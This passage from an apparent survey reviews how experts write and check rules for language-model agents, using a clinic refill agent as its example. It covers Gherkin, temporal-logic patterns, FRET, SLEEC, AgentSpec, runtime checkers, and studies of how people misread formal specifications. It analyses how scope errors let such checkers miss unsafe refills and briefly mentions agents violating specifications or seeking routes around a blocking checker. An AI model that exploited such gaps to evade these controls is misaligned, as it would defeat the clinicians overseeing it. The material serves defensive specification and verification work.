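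| Result | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 run, no failures | 95% |
| 30 runs, no failures | 9.5% |
| 30 runs, 1 failure | 14.9% |
| 299 runs, no failures | 1.0% |
| 2,995 runs, no failures | 0.1% |

These limits apply to each scenario separately. To bring the limit for each of the outline's four rows under 1%, the clinic would need 1,196 runs in total without a failure.

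They also apply only to the conditions of the test. Thirty runs with the same wording put a limit on the failure rate for that wording only, and patients will use others. The limit is weaker if the judge misses violations: if it notices only 80% of them, 30 apparent passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12%. *AgentAssay* defines an agent to include its prompt, tools, model version and sampling settings. If any of these changes, the clinic strictly speaking has a new agent and has to start counting runs again.

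*AgentAssay* proposes replacing the usual pass or fail with one of three verdicts, based on statistics from repeated runs. That seems right for anything that depends on the model's choices. But the run-time checker for the refill rule is ordinary software, so a test can give it an attempted refill directly, and one run per case is enough. The clinic can then reserve repeated runs for questions such as whether the agent looks for another route after the checker blocks a refill.

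An agent that works on test records can easily repeat a scenario, though the model calls cost money. Repetition is much harder with robots. *Automated Behaviour-Driven Acceptance Testing of Robotic Systems* (2025) notes that testers can usually run only some of the scenarios even once, because human judges are scarce, automation is lacking and the tests need real surroundings.

### What tests of agents have measured

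*A Behaviour-Driven Approach for Testing Requirements via User and System Stories* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff, 2023) applies Gherkin to agents that are not language models. Programmers write the agents' explicit beliefs, goals and plans in SARL, a language for building agents. The paper demonstrates the approach on a simulated search-and-rescue mission with drones. In one scenario, a drone that is already exploring receives another area and adds it to its queue. Cucumber runs the scenarios, and a second tool plants small faults in the code to check whether the tests detect them.

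This works well partly because the agent's beliefs are stored as data. A step definition can set the battery charge to 24 and check that the drone believes the battery is low. A language model has no such variable, so a tester has to create the situation through the prompt, the tools and the conversation.

Rodriguez and colleagues describe these stories as a format that domain experts and engineers can both understand. The queue scenario supports this. Others, such as "When I evaluate current_goal success / Then goal success is true", look more like code, and a rescue worker seems unlikely to write them. Even the readable parts leave decisions to the programmer. In one scenario, the drone has finished an area when it has explored more than 95% of it, but the program in the same paper also counts exactly 95% as finished. That difference hardly matters for a drone, but a similar one could matter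 for a maximum dose.

Quan and colleagues come closest to measuring the accuracy of such specifications for language-model agents. They had a language model extract rules from the agents' prompts, tool definitions and general knowledge of the business, and write them as 551 Given-When-Then specifications. Two of the researchers assessed these independently, with a third annotator to settle disagreements, and 88.0% were judged correct. The figure was 100% for rules from tool definitions but 80.6% for rules that the model inferred from general knowledge. The agents violated 89 specifications with one underlying model and 121 with another, which the researchers confirmed by reading the traces.

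This is good evidence that Given-When-Then specifications can expose real faults in language-model agents, but it isn't evidence about experts, because no airline or telecoms manager wrote the scenarios or judged whether they were right. *From Law to Gherkin* (2025) has the same limit, since language models wrote its scenarios from food-safety law, and nobody connected those scenarios to running tests. No study seems to measure how accurately domain experts write Gherkin for language-model agents.

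### An experiment with hazard analysis

Scenarios could start from the lists that safety engineers make of what could go wrong, an idea Wang and Wagner (2018) tested in *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development*. One method for making these lists, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), identifies actions that would be unsafe in certain conditions, such as a self-parking car that keeps moving towards an obstacle. In the resulting scenario, the Given step describes the general situation (the car is parking itself), the When step describes the trigger (the sensor reports an obstacle within the threshold distance) and the Then step describes the safe action (the car stops immediately).

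The participants were 44 students in a software engineering course at the University of Stuttgart. Half used BDD with a tool called JBehave. The other half did manual acceptance testing and wrote their criteria in Microsoft Word. Both groups received a list of 30 unsafe actions for a small robot vehicle. They had 30 minutes to write scenarios or criteria and another 30 to test the code.

BDD did not make the students faster. On the two vehicle systems, the BDD groups handled an average of 0.52 and 0.69 safety requirements per minute, against 0.58 and 0.67 for manual testing. The BDD groups also did not find significantly more planted faults. Their tests covered slightly more of the code, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057 and 0.051), so a larger experiment might well confirm a small advantage. The lack of speed may be partly because, as the video recordings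 show, the BDD students spent roughly 25% to 50% of their time on the file structure and naming rules that JBehave needs to match sentences to code.

The large difference was in how the students rated communication. On a scale from −2 to +2, BDD averaged 1.27 and 1.18, while manual testing averaged −0.05 and 0.01. The students gave these ratings after playing the developer and the business analyst for 15 minutes each, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence about real experts. A software student who plays an analyst already knows how tests work, and two people who feel they communicated well may still understand a rule differently. The experiment also couldn't show whether BDD helps people discover hazards, because everyone received the hazards in advance.

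### How software teams use BDD

*On the Real World Practice of Behaviour Driven Development* (Islam, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 19% of respondents reported using BDD. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* summarises a survey of 75 practitioners in 26 countries, who reported that BDD helps teams describe requirements in the terms of their field and helps later developers understand what the code is for. It also summarises interviews with 42 members of agile teams, which found that BDD can improve collaboration and reduce ambiguity. Most of this testimony presumably comes from people who build software, so it shows that they find the scenarios useful, but not that their customers read them.

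It is hard to find out who writes the scenarios. Islam analysed 493 public code repositories that contain Gherkin, but a repository records who saved a file, and a programmer may have typed what a customer dictated. Islam also took part in the work at an avionics company and interviewed staff. The difficulties there included persuading developers and the customer to use BDD, and choosing how much detail to put in a scenario. Gherkin also had no good way to describe simultaneous events, which would make it awkward to write a scenario in which a pharmacist withdraws her approval while the refill agent is preparing the order.

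*On the use of user interface specific domain Gherkin* (Alshammari, 2025) reports that, in earlier studies, stakeholders struggled to express requirements in Gherkin using the concepts of their own business. Alshammari tested a version that describes visible parts of the screen, such as buttons and text boxes. In a laboratory experiment, people who did not work in software found this version significantly easier to write than the business version and marginally easier to understand.

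This conflicts with North's advice to keep fields and buttons out of scenarios. Both could be right, since screen wording gives novices something concrete to describe but makes scenarios break when the screen changes. Teams that test agents may not have the choice, because much of what an agent does happens in tool calls and conversation, with no button for the pharmacist to describe. She would have to write about approvals and refills, which is closer to the style that Alshammari's participants found harder.

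Scenarios also need maintenance. *Given, When, Then, Again* (2026) cites two industrial cases in which maintenance was the main cost once the scenarios were in place, and lists duplicated setup steps and easily broken checks among the common complaints. *Bridging Behavior and Implementation* adds that people have trouble finding, understanding and updating scenarios as a collection grows. Domain experts are likely to have more trouble with this than programmers, since they have other work and may look at the scenarios only a few times a year.

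*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) examined a newer practice in which programmers write specifications and an AI agent produces the code from them. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners and analyzed 266 repositories, and found that specifications still took effort to write and went out of date as the code changed. Participants said their agents worked more reliably with specifications but couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models, and the agents still departed from the specifications.

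On this evidence, Given-When-Then only partly serves non-technical people. They can probably read a well-written scenario and judge whether the outcome is correct, and discussing it seems valuable. Writing scenarios is harder for them, and they depend on programmers for the step definitions. If the clinic later gives its agent an e-mail tool, the sentence "the agent does not send the refill" will still look correct to the pharmacist, but a programmer will have to remember to update the code behind it, which checks only the old tool.

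## Templates, rule forms and pattern libraries

In Gherkin, the expert writes a sentence and a programmer then decides what it means. With a template, a specialist in formal notation first chooses a sentence frame, such as "[A] must come before [B]", and defines once what it means for every possible run. The expert then fills in the blanks, and a program can turn the sentence into a formula without anyone having to interpret it.

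A template's fixed wording defines only part of a rule's meaning, though. In "[pharmacist approves] must come before [agent sends]", the specialist has defined "must come before", but someone at the clinic still has to say which record counts as an approval. Templates remove errors in translating order and time, but, like Gherkin, they don't define the terms people put in them.

A language model can also fill in a template's blanks. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), a model reads a user's request and proposes obligations in a small set of fixed forms. Ordinary code, not the model, turns the forms into logical formulas and rejects any form that names an unknown tool.

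### Enough temporal logic to read a template

The templates below need five operators of temporal logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| X p | p holds at the next step |
| p U q | q happens at some point, and p holds at every step before it |
| p W q | the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p holds throughout |

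The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

The two versions of "until" are easy to confuse. The refill rule needs the weaker version, ¬send W approve, which allows a run where the pharmacist refuses and the agent correctly sends nothing. The stronger version, ¬send U approve, rules out that run because it also requires that an approval eventually comes. A pharmacist who fills in a template doesn't have to choose between them because the specialist has already done so.

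Even specialists find such details hard, which is a good reason to settle them once. *Events in Property Patterns*, by Chechik and Păun, works through a formula for saying that something never happens between two events, where an event is a change such as a magnet switching off. The obvious formula starts checking one step too early. Correcting this creates a problem when events coincide, and correcting that leaves a formula that doesn't cover the last step of the interval, which a third correction fixes.

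### Five patterns and five scopes

The best-known templates are the property specification patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published in the late 1990s. There are nine in the version that Chechik and Păun extended. Here are five of them, filled in for the refill agent and applied to a whole run:

| Pattern | Filled in | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never changes a dose | G ¬change_dose |
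| Existence | The agent reports to the clinic at some point | F report |
| Universality | The log is on throughout | G log_on |
| Response | An answer follows every request | G(request → F answer) |
| Precedence | Approval precedes sending | ¬send W approve |

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the run to which it applies. The scope can be the whole run or only the part before an event R, after an event Q, between Q and R, or after Q until R. The last two differ only when R never follows Q, in which case "between" doesn't apply and "after … until" continues to the end of the run.

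These patterns predate language models by decades but also suit agents. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) considers an assistant that might leak private appointments, and suggests a cautious rule that blocks e-mail once the assistant has listed calendar events. This is absence with the scope "after Q":

G(list_events → G ¬send_email)

*VIGIL* (2026) takes requirements from the documents that come with an agent's skills (packaged sets of tools) and maps them to the precedence, response and absence patterns. It interprets the patterns over finite traces because an agent's run ends, so a run violates the response pattern if it stops before the required response occurs.

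### One approval, many refills

The refill rule seems to be a textbook case of precedence. Let "send" stand for sending a controlled drug. Over the whole run, the filled template gives

¬send W approve

This restricts only the steps before the first approval, so if the trace covers several months, an approval in March allows April's refill and every later one, for every patient.

The pharmacist filled both blanks correctly, and the sentence "approval precedes sending" still sounds like her rule. The fault is in the scope. She could limit the rule to the time between a request and its closure, which in Chechik and Păun's version of the pattern is

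G((request ∧ F close) → (¬send U (approve ∨ close)))

or to the time after a request until its closure:

G(request → (¬send W (approve ∨ close)))

Or the developers could drop the scopes and give each request r its own copy of the rule:

¬send(r) W approve(r)

Each run in this table contains one refill that the pharmacist would reject:

| Run | Whole run | Between request and closure | After request until closure | Separate copy for each request |
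|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, send 1, close 1 | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Request 1, approve 1, send 1, close 1, request 2, send 2, close 2 | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| The same, but nobody closes request 2 | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Request 1, request 2, approve 1, send 2, close both | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Request 1, approve 1, send 1, send 1 again, close 1 | missed | missed | missed | missed |

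The "between" version is also a poor choice for a run-time checker. The rule applies only if someone later closes the request, and the checker can't determine that when the agent tries to send.

Both scoped versions fail when requests overlap, because an approval for one patient ends the ban for the other. A separate copy for each request fixes this, but it still lets the agent send the same refill twice. The pharmacist needs a second rule that allows at most one sending per request:

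¬F(send(r) ∧ X F send(r))

Dwyer's catalogue has a pattern for such limits, called bounded existence. Chechik and Păun left it out of their extension because they considered it too convoluted to be useful in practice.

If the pharmacist approves a request and then withdraws the approval, the separate copies still let the agent send. The absence pattern can close this gap, with the scope "after withdrawal until a new approval":

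G(withdraw(r) → (¬send(r) W approve(r)))

A simpler rule works if the clinic's software stores the current status of each request. G(send(r) → approved(r)) requires only that the request is marked "approved" at the moment of sending. This handles overlapping requests and withdrawals without an ordering pattern, though it still allows duplicates. It therefore matters whether "approved" means a past event or a current status, but the template doesn't include that question.

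Some rule languages for agents let the author tie a rule to one case. In a retail example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, the agent may read a customer's details only if it has already looked the customer up by email address, or by name and postcode, and that lookup returned the customer number it is now using. *MENTOR* (2026) attaches every requirement to an entity, which may combine several values, such as the two ends of a route. A clinic could combine the request number, drug and dose, so that an approval for 10 tablets would not apply if the patient changed the request to 60.

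Most pharmacists could not find these faults by reading the formulas, but they could judge the runs in the table. A tool that offers the precedence pattern should therefore show such runs before it accepts the rule.

### Patterns for robot missions

A robot catalogue gives distinct names to meanings that English tends to blur. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, start from the instruction to visit the kitchen and the office. This may or may not imply an order. Suppose that the kitchen has to come first. An engineer might write

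F(kitchen ∧ F office)

but this also accepts a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. To forbid the early visit, the engineer has to add

¬office U kitchen

The first formula is the catalogue's Sequenced Visit pattern, and the two formulas together are its Ordered Visit pattern. Strict Ordered Visit also forbids the robot from returning to the kitchen before it reaches the office. The catalogue's 22 patterns cover movement, things to avoid and reactions to events. Each entry gives the intent in words, the formula, possible variations, known uses and related patterns.

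The researchers derived the catalogue from 245 mission requirements in robotics papers. They also built PsAlM, a tool that lets users combine patterns in a restricted form of English and generates the formula. With Bosch and PAL Robotics, they defined five scenarios, including hospital deliveries and a night patrol of a shop, and real robots carried out the resulting plans. This shows the formulas work in practice once someone has chosen suitable patterns.

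### EARS and FRET

Engineers who write requirements for aircraft and other large systems often use fixed sentence forms. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce introduced one widely used set, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), in 2009. Its keywords indicate the kind of condition: "when" for an event, "while" for a state, "where" for an optional feature, and "if … then" for something unwanted. For the refill agent:

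> When a patient requests a controlled drug, the agent shall ask a pharmacist for approval.
>
> If no pharmacist replies within four hours, then the agent shall alert the on-call doctor.

The second form is useful because it prompts the author to think about failures. But EARS regulates only the wording of a sentence and doesn't assign it a formula, so two readers can still disagree about whether the agent may send the refill in the meantime.

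NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) adds the formula. The author writes in a restricted language with slots for the scope, the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and FRET translates the result into temporal logic. The timing slot takes phrases such as "immediately", "within 10 minutes" or "until". An example would be:

> When refill_requested, the refill_agent shall within 10 minutes satisfy pharmacist_notified.

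The pharmacist can still choose the wrong slots in FRET. "The refill_agent shall until approved satisfy !send", where the exclamation mark means "not", has the same fault as the precedence pattern applied over the whole run. Once "approved" has been true, the requirement no longer restricts sending.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that putting such sentences in an agent's prompt is not enough to get their benefit. The paper tested how accurately language models evaluated constraints based on seven temporal patterns, five of them from the literature on property patterns. Each pattern was presented in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula. No version was reliably better across models and patterns. The advantage of a precise template probably comes from the program that evaluates the formula, so an expert who fills in a template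 should find out whether such a program exists.

### Rules with "unless"

Professional rules have many exceptions, which the patterns handle awkwardly. The SLEEC language, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express, gives exceptions a place of their own. Calinescu and colleagues use this rule for their care robot:

> when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

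Capitalized terms are events, which happen at a moment, and lowercase terms are measures, which the agent can read whenever it needs them. Every term has to correspond to something the agent can sense or do. Technical and non-technical people helped define the language, though this alone doesn't show that either group uses it accurately.

A constructed rule for the refill agent could have two exceptions:

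```
when RefillRequested and drugControlled
  then AskPharmacist within 1 hour
  unless pharmacyClosed then AskOnCallDoctor within 1 hour
  unless overdoseSuspected then AlertNurse within 1 minute
```

If the pharmacy is closed and the agent also suspects an overdose, the outermost exception, the one written last, takes precedence, so the agent alerts a nurse. If the pharmacist had written the two exceptions in the opposite order, the agent would ask the on-call doctor about the refill, and nobody would hear about the overdose for up to an hour. This would be an easy mistake to make because the order of two exceptions rarely matters in ordinary English.

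An exception can also specify no response, in which case the rule doesn't apply at all. Suppose a pharmacist writes a rule that forbids the agent to send morphine without approval "unless patientDying". She may want a doctor to approve when the patient is dying, but her exception only removes the ban. Unless another rule applies, the agent may then send the morphine without asking anyone.

Time limits need similar care. The care robot's ban on calling for help expires after four minutes. A refill rule with the same form, "not SendRefill within 60 minutes", would expire after an hour whether or not a pharmacist had replied. SLEEC is better suited to rules that require a response within a set time than to bans that must stay in force until someone gives approval. Tools can find conflicts between SLEEC rules, but none of these three faults involves a conflict.

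### Trigger, check and enforcement

Written out in AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, the refill rule might be:

```
rule @hold_controlled_refill
trigger
  send_refill
check
  is_controlled_drug
  !approved_for_this_request
enforce
  stop
end
```

The rule applies only if all the conditions under "check" are true. A clinic that also wants to stop every emergency refill therefore needs a second rule with the same trigger. This restriction is reasonable because it gives each reason for blocking its own name and enforcement.

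Wang and colleagues wrote a rule for a household robot that stops it from pouring if the target isn't something that may get wet. The rule is short because each condition is the name of a program. The program that checks the target keeps a list of permitted targets, such as houseplants. A safety officer would have to read that list as well as the rule to know whether the robot may pour into the bathtub.

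The problem of March and April can therefore recur inside "approved_for_this_request". The program receives the whole run so far. If the programmer makes it search for any approval, the April refill goes out even though the rule's text is exactly what the pharmacist wanted. With precedence patterns, this mistake is in the formula, where a specialist can find it, but with AgentSpec it is in the code.

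Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on simulated household tasks in ten categories of danger. The robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without the rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. These results are strong evidence that the form can express these rules and that the checker enforces them. But the researchers wrote the rules themselves, from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the test provides little evidence about whether a safety officer would have thought of the rules or could have written the programs.

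### What the coverage figures measure

One argument for patterns is their high coverage. Dwyer and colleagues collected over 500 temporal properties from existing specifications, and over 90% of them fitted one of the patterns, according to Chechik and Păun. Menghi and colleagues report that their patterns for robots could express 370 of 436 requirements written in English (85%) and 1,154 of 1,251 specifications written in logic (92%).

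The 92% describes the catalogue after the researchers had adjusted it to the test material. Of the 1,216 formulas that came from Spectra, a tool for developing robot software, only 424 (35%) matched a pattern or a simple combination of patterns at first. The researchers then added variants of their reaction patterns, which covered 442 more formulas. They also counted 127 statements about the robot's starting state, which contain no temporal operator, and reformulated 129 formulas that referred to the past. These are legitimate ways to improve a catalogue, but coverage of a new collection might be lower.

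A pattern catalogue can't express every simple rule. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) combines Dwyer's and Menghi's patterns in a shared library, and each robot's catalogue contains a subset of them. The catalogue for a delivery robot has eight patterns and can't express "never pick up bottle 2 at house 4", because none of them allows this combination of a place and an object. A more general translator has to handle such rules.

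Even perfect coverage would not show that a pharmacist can pick the right pattern. The collected formulas came from people who already knew temporal logic and had already decided what they meant, and a researcher then checked whether some pattern fitted. The pharmacist has to start with an intention she may not have fully worked out and choose one pattern and one scope. The first three versions of the refill rule in the table are all precedence with different scopes, so each would count as a success in a coverage study, whichever one she meant.

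Menghi and colleagues also provide the best evidence here that choosing a pattern is difficult. Two of the researchers, who had both helped to write the catalogue, independently picked patterns for the 436 English requirements. At least one of them found 102 requirements ambiguous, and another 66 could not be expressed with the patterns. Both considered the remaining 268 clear, but they chose the same patterns for only 112 of them (42%).

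Some of the different choices may have been equivalent, since the study compared the patterns and not the behaviour they allow. The requirements also came from other people's projects, whereas an expert who writes her own rule at least knows what she wants. Even so, newcomers to the catalogue probably wouldn't do much better. Menghi and colleagues see the disagreements as a sign that patterns help to reveal ambiguity. That is true when two people choose independently and compare their answers, but a pharmacist who works alone has no second formula to alert her to the ambiguity.

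Chechik and Păun write that patterns let non-experts read and write formal specifications. Testing that claim requires experiments with non-experts, since coverage figures can't support it.

### Shared rule libraries

If every clinic's refill agent needs roughly the same rules, specialists could write them once and share them. Dantas and colleagues propose a peer-reviewed library of rules for common agent safety properties, such as logging in before accessing data, using no more data than necessary, and asking a human before an irreversible action. They see AgentVerify as a starting point because its rules cover memory, tool use, the use of skills, and the points at which a human must take part. They also rate the AgentVerify study as at high risk of bias, so its rules would need further review before anyone relied on them.

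Small examples of reuse already exist. AgentProof, another system in their survey, applies the same checks to agents built with four different software frameworks. Of 18 agent workflows it examined, 55% failed a policy that requires a human to approve certain steps. Wang and colleagues used AgentSpec to enforce traffic rules for self-driving cars from an earlier project, and the simulated cars complied in every run of eight scenarios. The earlier project had also defined the conditions and actions, which helped. According to *AutoSpec*, deployed agents typically come with expert-designed rules for known hazards, such as a ban on a command that deletes all files.

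Researchers and engineers wrote most of the specifications in these examples. Under *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for agent security, engineers would also write the policies, in ordinary language or a rule language, and update them across environments without changing the model. The policies work through the text the model reads, not through a separate checker.

Domain experts could have a larger role as reviewers. Dantas and colleagues suggest dividing a specification by area so that people who know each area can audit it separately. *MENTOR* makes such reviews easier by linking each requirement to the sentence in the manual it came from. A pharmacist could read that sentence and judge whether the rule matches it, as long as someone explains the formula or shows her how it applies to example cases.

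A library's reviewers can't settle how a rule should work in a particular workplace. Suppose a hospital adopts the clinic's refill rule. Its software probably has different names for the same actions, which is a small problem, but it may also lack a record that the rule needs. If doctors approve refills by phone and nobody enters the call, the checker will block those refills. The hospital might have to change how its doctors work before it can use the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded runs against formal rules, concludes that the value of such rules depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

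The hospital also has to connect its records to the blanks. *VeriGuard* requires a function that turns the agent's data into the policy's inputs, and in the experiments a language model performed this step. Any proof of the policy doesn't cover this step, so the model could misclassify "discussed with Dr Lee" as an approval. Similarly, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* notes that labels such as "private" have to be assigned while the agent is running, and suggests that users might confirm them.

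A shared rule may also have the wrong scope for its new purpose. "Log in before access" and "ask a human before an irreversible action" both have the precedence form. Requiring the first step once per run works for logins if each session is a separate run, because one login per session is usually enough. For irreversible actions, it would let one approval cover every later action. A library should therefore state whether each rule applies once per run, once per user or once per action, and the hospital should check that this matches its own practice.

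Finally, workplaces differ in how much risk they accept. For the assistant that might reveal private appointments, the same paper describes looser alternatives to blocking e-mail altogether. The system could hide unrelated appointments from the model before it writes, or allow only e-mails that follow an approved template. Templates would suit a clinic that sends the same few reminders every day, but not a law firm whose letters are all different. Someone at each workplace has to make this choice and revisit it when the agent gets a new tool or model.

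## Experiments on reading and checking specifications

A pharmacist who adopts a refill rule from a shared library, or receives a machine-readable version of her own rule, has to decide whether it is right. Few researchers have tested whether people can do this. Many assume they can, because every symbol in a formal rule has a fixed meaning that someone can put into words. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none asked anyone except its own authors to interpret a specification.

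### Does this rule guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 adults, recruited from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants rated their familiarity with formal methods on a five-point scale. The researchers lowered some of these ratings because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After this adjustment, 49 participants were below 4 and 13 were at 4 or 5.

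Each question showed a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue player has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into any red players, who never move. Next to the grid was a specification in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with time limits and numerical quantities. It restricted the plans that blue could follow, and participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
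- It is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- It is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

If τ is a plan and φ is the specification, the first answer requires both

∃τ (τ ⊨ φ) and ∀τ (τ ⊨ φ → blue wins in τ)

In a constructed example, blue starts at home, and the specification requires that blue reach the flag within 20 steps, be at home at some point within those 20 steps, and never touch red. Blue can meet these requirements and win by fetching the flag and carrying it home. But blue can also walk to the flag and stay there, which meets all three requirements without winning, because blue was at home at the start. This one plan is enough to prove the specification invalid, but the reader has to think of it.

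After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications. The average score was 13.6, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the specifications were valid. The participants differed in ability. If they had all been equally good, the standard deviation would have been only about 9 points.

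Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented lines of English, and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, although every specification in the study was fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

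Participants erred mostly by accepting specifications that allowed blue to lose. They were wrong about these more often than right (d = −1.12), but right more often than wrong about valid specifications (d = 0.82). Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Siu and colleagues call this pattern an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Stopping there gives the wrong answer in the constructed example.

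Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with higher scores (rank correlation 0.28). Scores still varied widely among the 13 familiar participants, who were very confident in both their right and wrong answers. Across all 62 participants, confidence was barely higher for correct answers (d = 0.09). A reviewer's confidence about a rule may therefore be almost no evidence that she is right.

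A bias towards acceptance makes approval less informative. Let w be the share of draft rules that are wrong, g the share of right rules that a reviewer approves, and b the share of wrong rules that she approves. Among the approved rules, the share that is still wrong is

wb / (wb + (1 − w)g)

Suppose that 20% of the draft rules are wrong and the pharmacist approves 90% of the right ones. If she also approves 30% of the wrong ones, about 8% of the approved rules are wrong. If she approves 70% of the wrong ones, about 16% of the approved rules are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 20% before her review. These rates are invented, since no experiment has measured them for pharmacists.

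### How much the difficulty of the task explains

Siu and colleagues set a hard task. Participants had just learned the game and the notation, and they had to consider every plan a specification allowed, without a computer or example plans. They also had no sense of how often such specifications are valid, whereas a pharmacist who has reviewed one tool's drafts for a year would know roughly how often it makes mistakes. Participants were paid more for more right answers, but nobody faced the consequences of approving a dangerous rule.

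The pharmacist should find it easier to check "do not send a controlled drug without approval" than to do the capture-the-flag task, because the rule is a single ban and she knows the field. Her task would be closer to capture-the-flag if a developer gave her the agent's complete rules and asked whether they prevent every unsafe refill. The 45% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how accurately she would check one rule, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply their results directly to real-world validation.

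Knowing the field could also cause mistakes. Siu and colleagues summarise earlier studies by Vinter and others of computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. When a specification referred to real-world things, these readers tended to apply everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. A pharmacist could similarly read "approved" as "approved for this request", because that is how approval works in her pharmacy, and miss that the rule accepts last month's approval. In those studies, years of experience with formal methods best predicted accurate reading. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

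Difficulty also doesn't fully explain why participants accepted so many bad specifications. Someone who doesn't understand the task could reject good specifications as easily as accept bad ones. A weaker form of the same bias also appears when people judge one run at a time, which is much easier.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

The data on single runs come from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied what people get wrong in linear temporal logic, the notation behind the "always", "eventually" and "until" formulas of the previous section. Two of them had attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

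The study ran in four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions and answered each other's, and the researchers turned the most revealing questions into a test. The later rounds involved 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers with some experience of the logic, and 11 students who reasoned aloud as they worked. Most questions concerned a panel of red, green and blue lights. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given run satisfied a formula.

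| Share of wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students reasoning aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People in the study made roughly twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, which favours having a model or a specialist draft the formula and the expert only check it. However, a translation into English can hide a misunderstanding. Someone who translates "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" has copied the formula's words and may still misunderstand "until". The participants also all had some exposure to the logic, and the formulas were tiny, so a pharmacist would probably do worse than they did.

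Judging single runs seems even easier. In the second round, the researchers traced 64 of 513 answers about single runs, about 12%, to a specific misunderstanding. Part of this advantage is luck, because a guess on a yes/no question is right half the time.

Several of the misunderstandings could lead a reader to approve a faulty rule. One concerns a missing "always". A formula such as

controlled → ask_pharmacist

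restricts only the first step of a run. To apply at every step, it needs a G in front. English speakers hear "if the drug is controlled, ask the pharmacist" as a standing instruction, and participants often read formulas this way too. A pharmacist who mentally adds the missing "always" will approve a rule that protects the first step and nothing after it. Leaving out "always" was also the commonest error when people wrote formulas.

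Participants also often mistook the strong "until" for the weak one, which accounted for 29 of the 64 errors above. A reader who makes this mistake will accept ¬send U approve as the refill rule without noticing that it requires an approval to come eventually.

Some participants also wrongly thought that the first condition must stop when the second begins. They would read "wait U approve" as requiring the agent to stop waiting once approval arrives. The formula doesn't restrict what the agent does after approval, so an agent that keeps waiting forever after approval still satisfies it.

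Replacing symbols with English words can introduce new mistakes. The students in the second round used a language called Electrum, where "after(p)" means that p holds at the next step. In English, "after" usually connects two events, and several students wrote it between two conditions. Electrum accepted these formulas but gave them a different meaning. The researchers then renamed the operator "next_state" for their students, and their data suggest this helped. Template languages such as FRET and SLEEC also rely on everyday words, so their designers should test how people outside the project understand each word.

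Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers about single runs and found that participants had more trouble with runs that broke the formula than with runs that satisfied it. In one of the later rounds, participants did not judge the runs that broke it significantly better than chance. The bias was weaker than in capture the flag, perhaps because these participants had training and only two answers to choose from. It is still worrying, because a safety reviewer's main job is to notice violations.

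Greenman's group later extended its catalogue of errors. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) covers both runs that go on forever and runs that end, which are more relevant to agents. The group has also used the catalogue for teaching. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the correct reading of "x until y" with the belief that x must become false when y becomes true.

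### Patterns compared with formulas

Ready-made patterns ought to prevent some of these errors, since a pattern such as "approval precedes sending" contains no operator to misread. *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) tested how well people understand existing rules in three notations: temporal logic, Dwyer's property patterns, and an event-processing language. In the event-processing language, a rule's author writes queries that search a stream of events and specifies how each match changes the verdict. A refill rule could start as "satisfied" and change to "violated" if a refill goes out without prior approval.

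Czepa and Zdun randomly assigned 216 participants across two experiments to one notation each. Participants understood the patterns best, then the event-processing language, then temporal logic. The differences were statistically significant and appeared again when the experiment was repeated.

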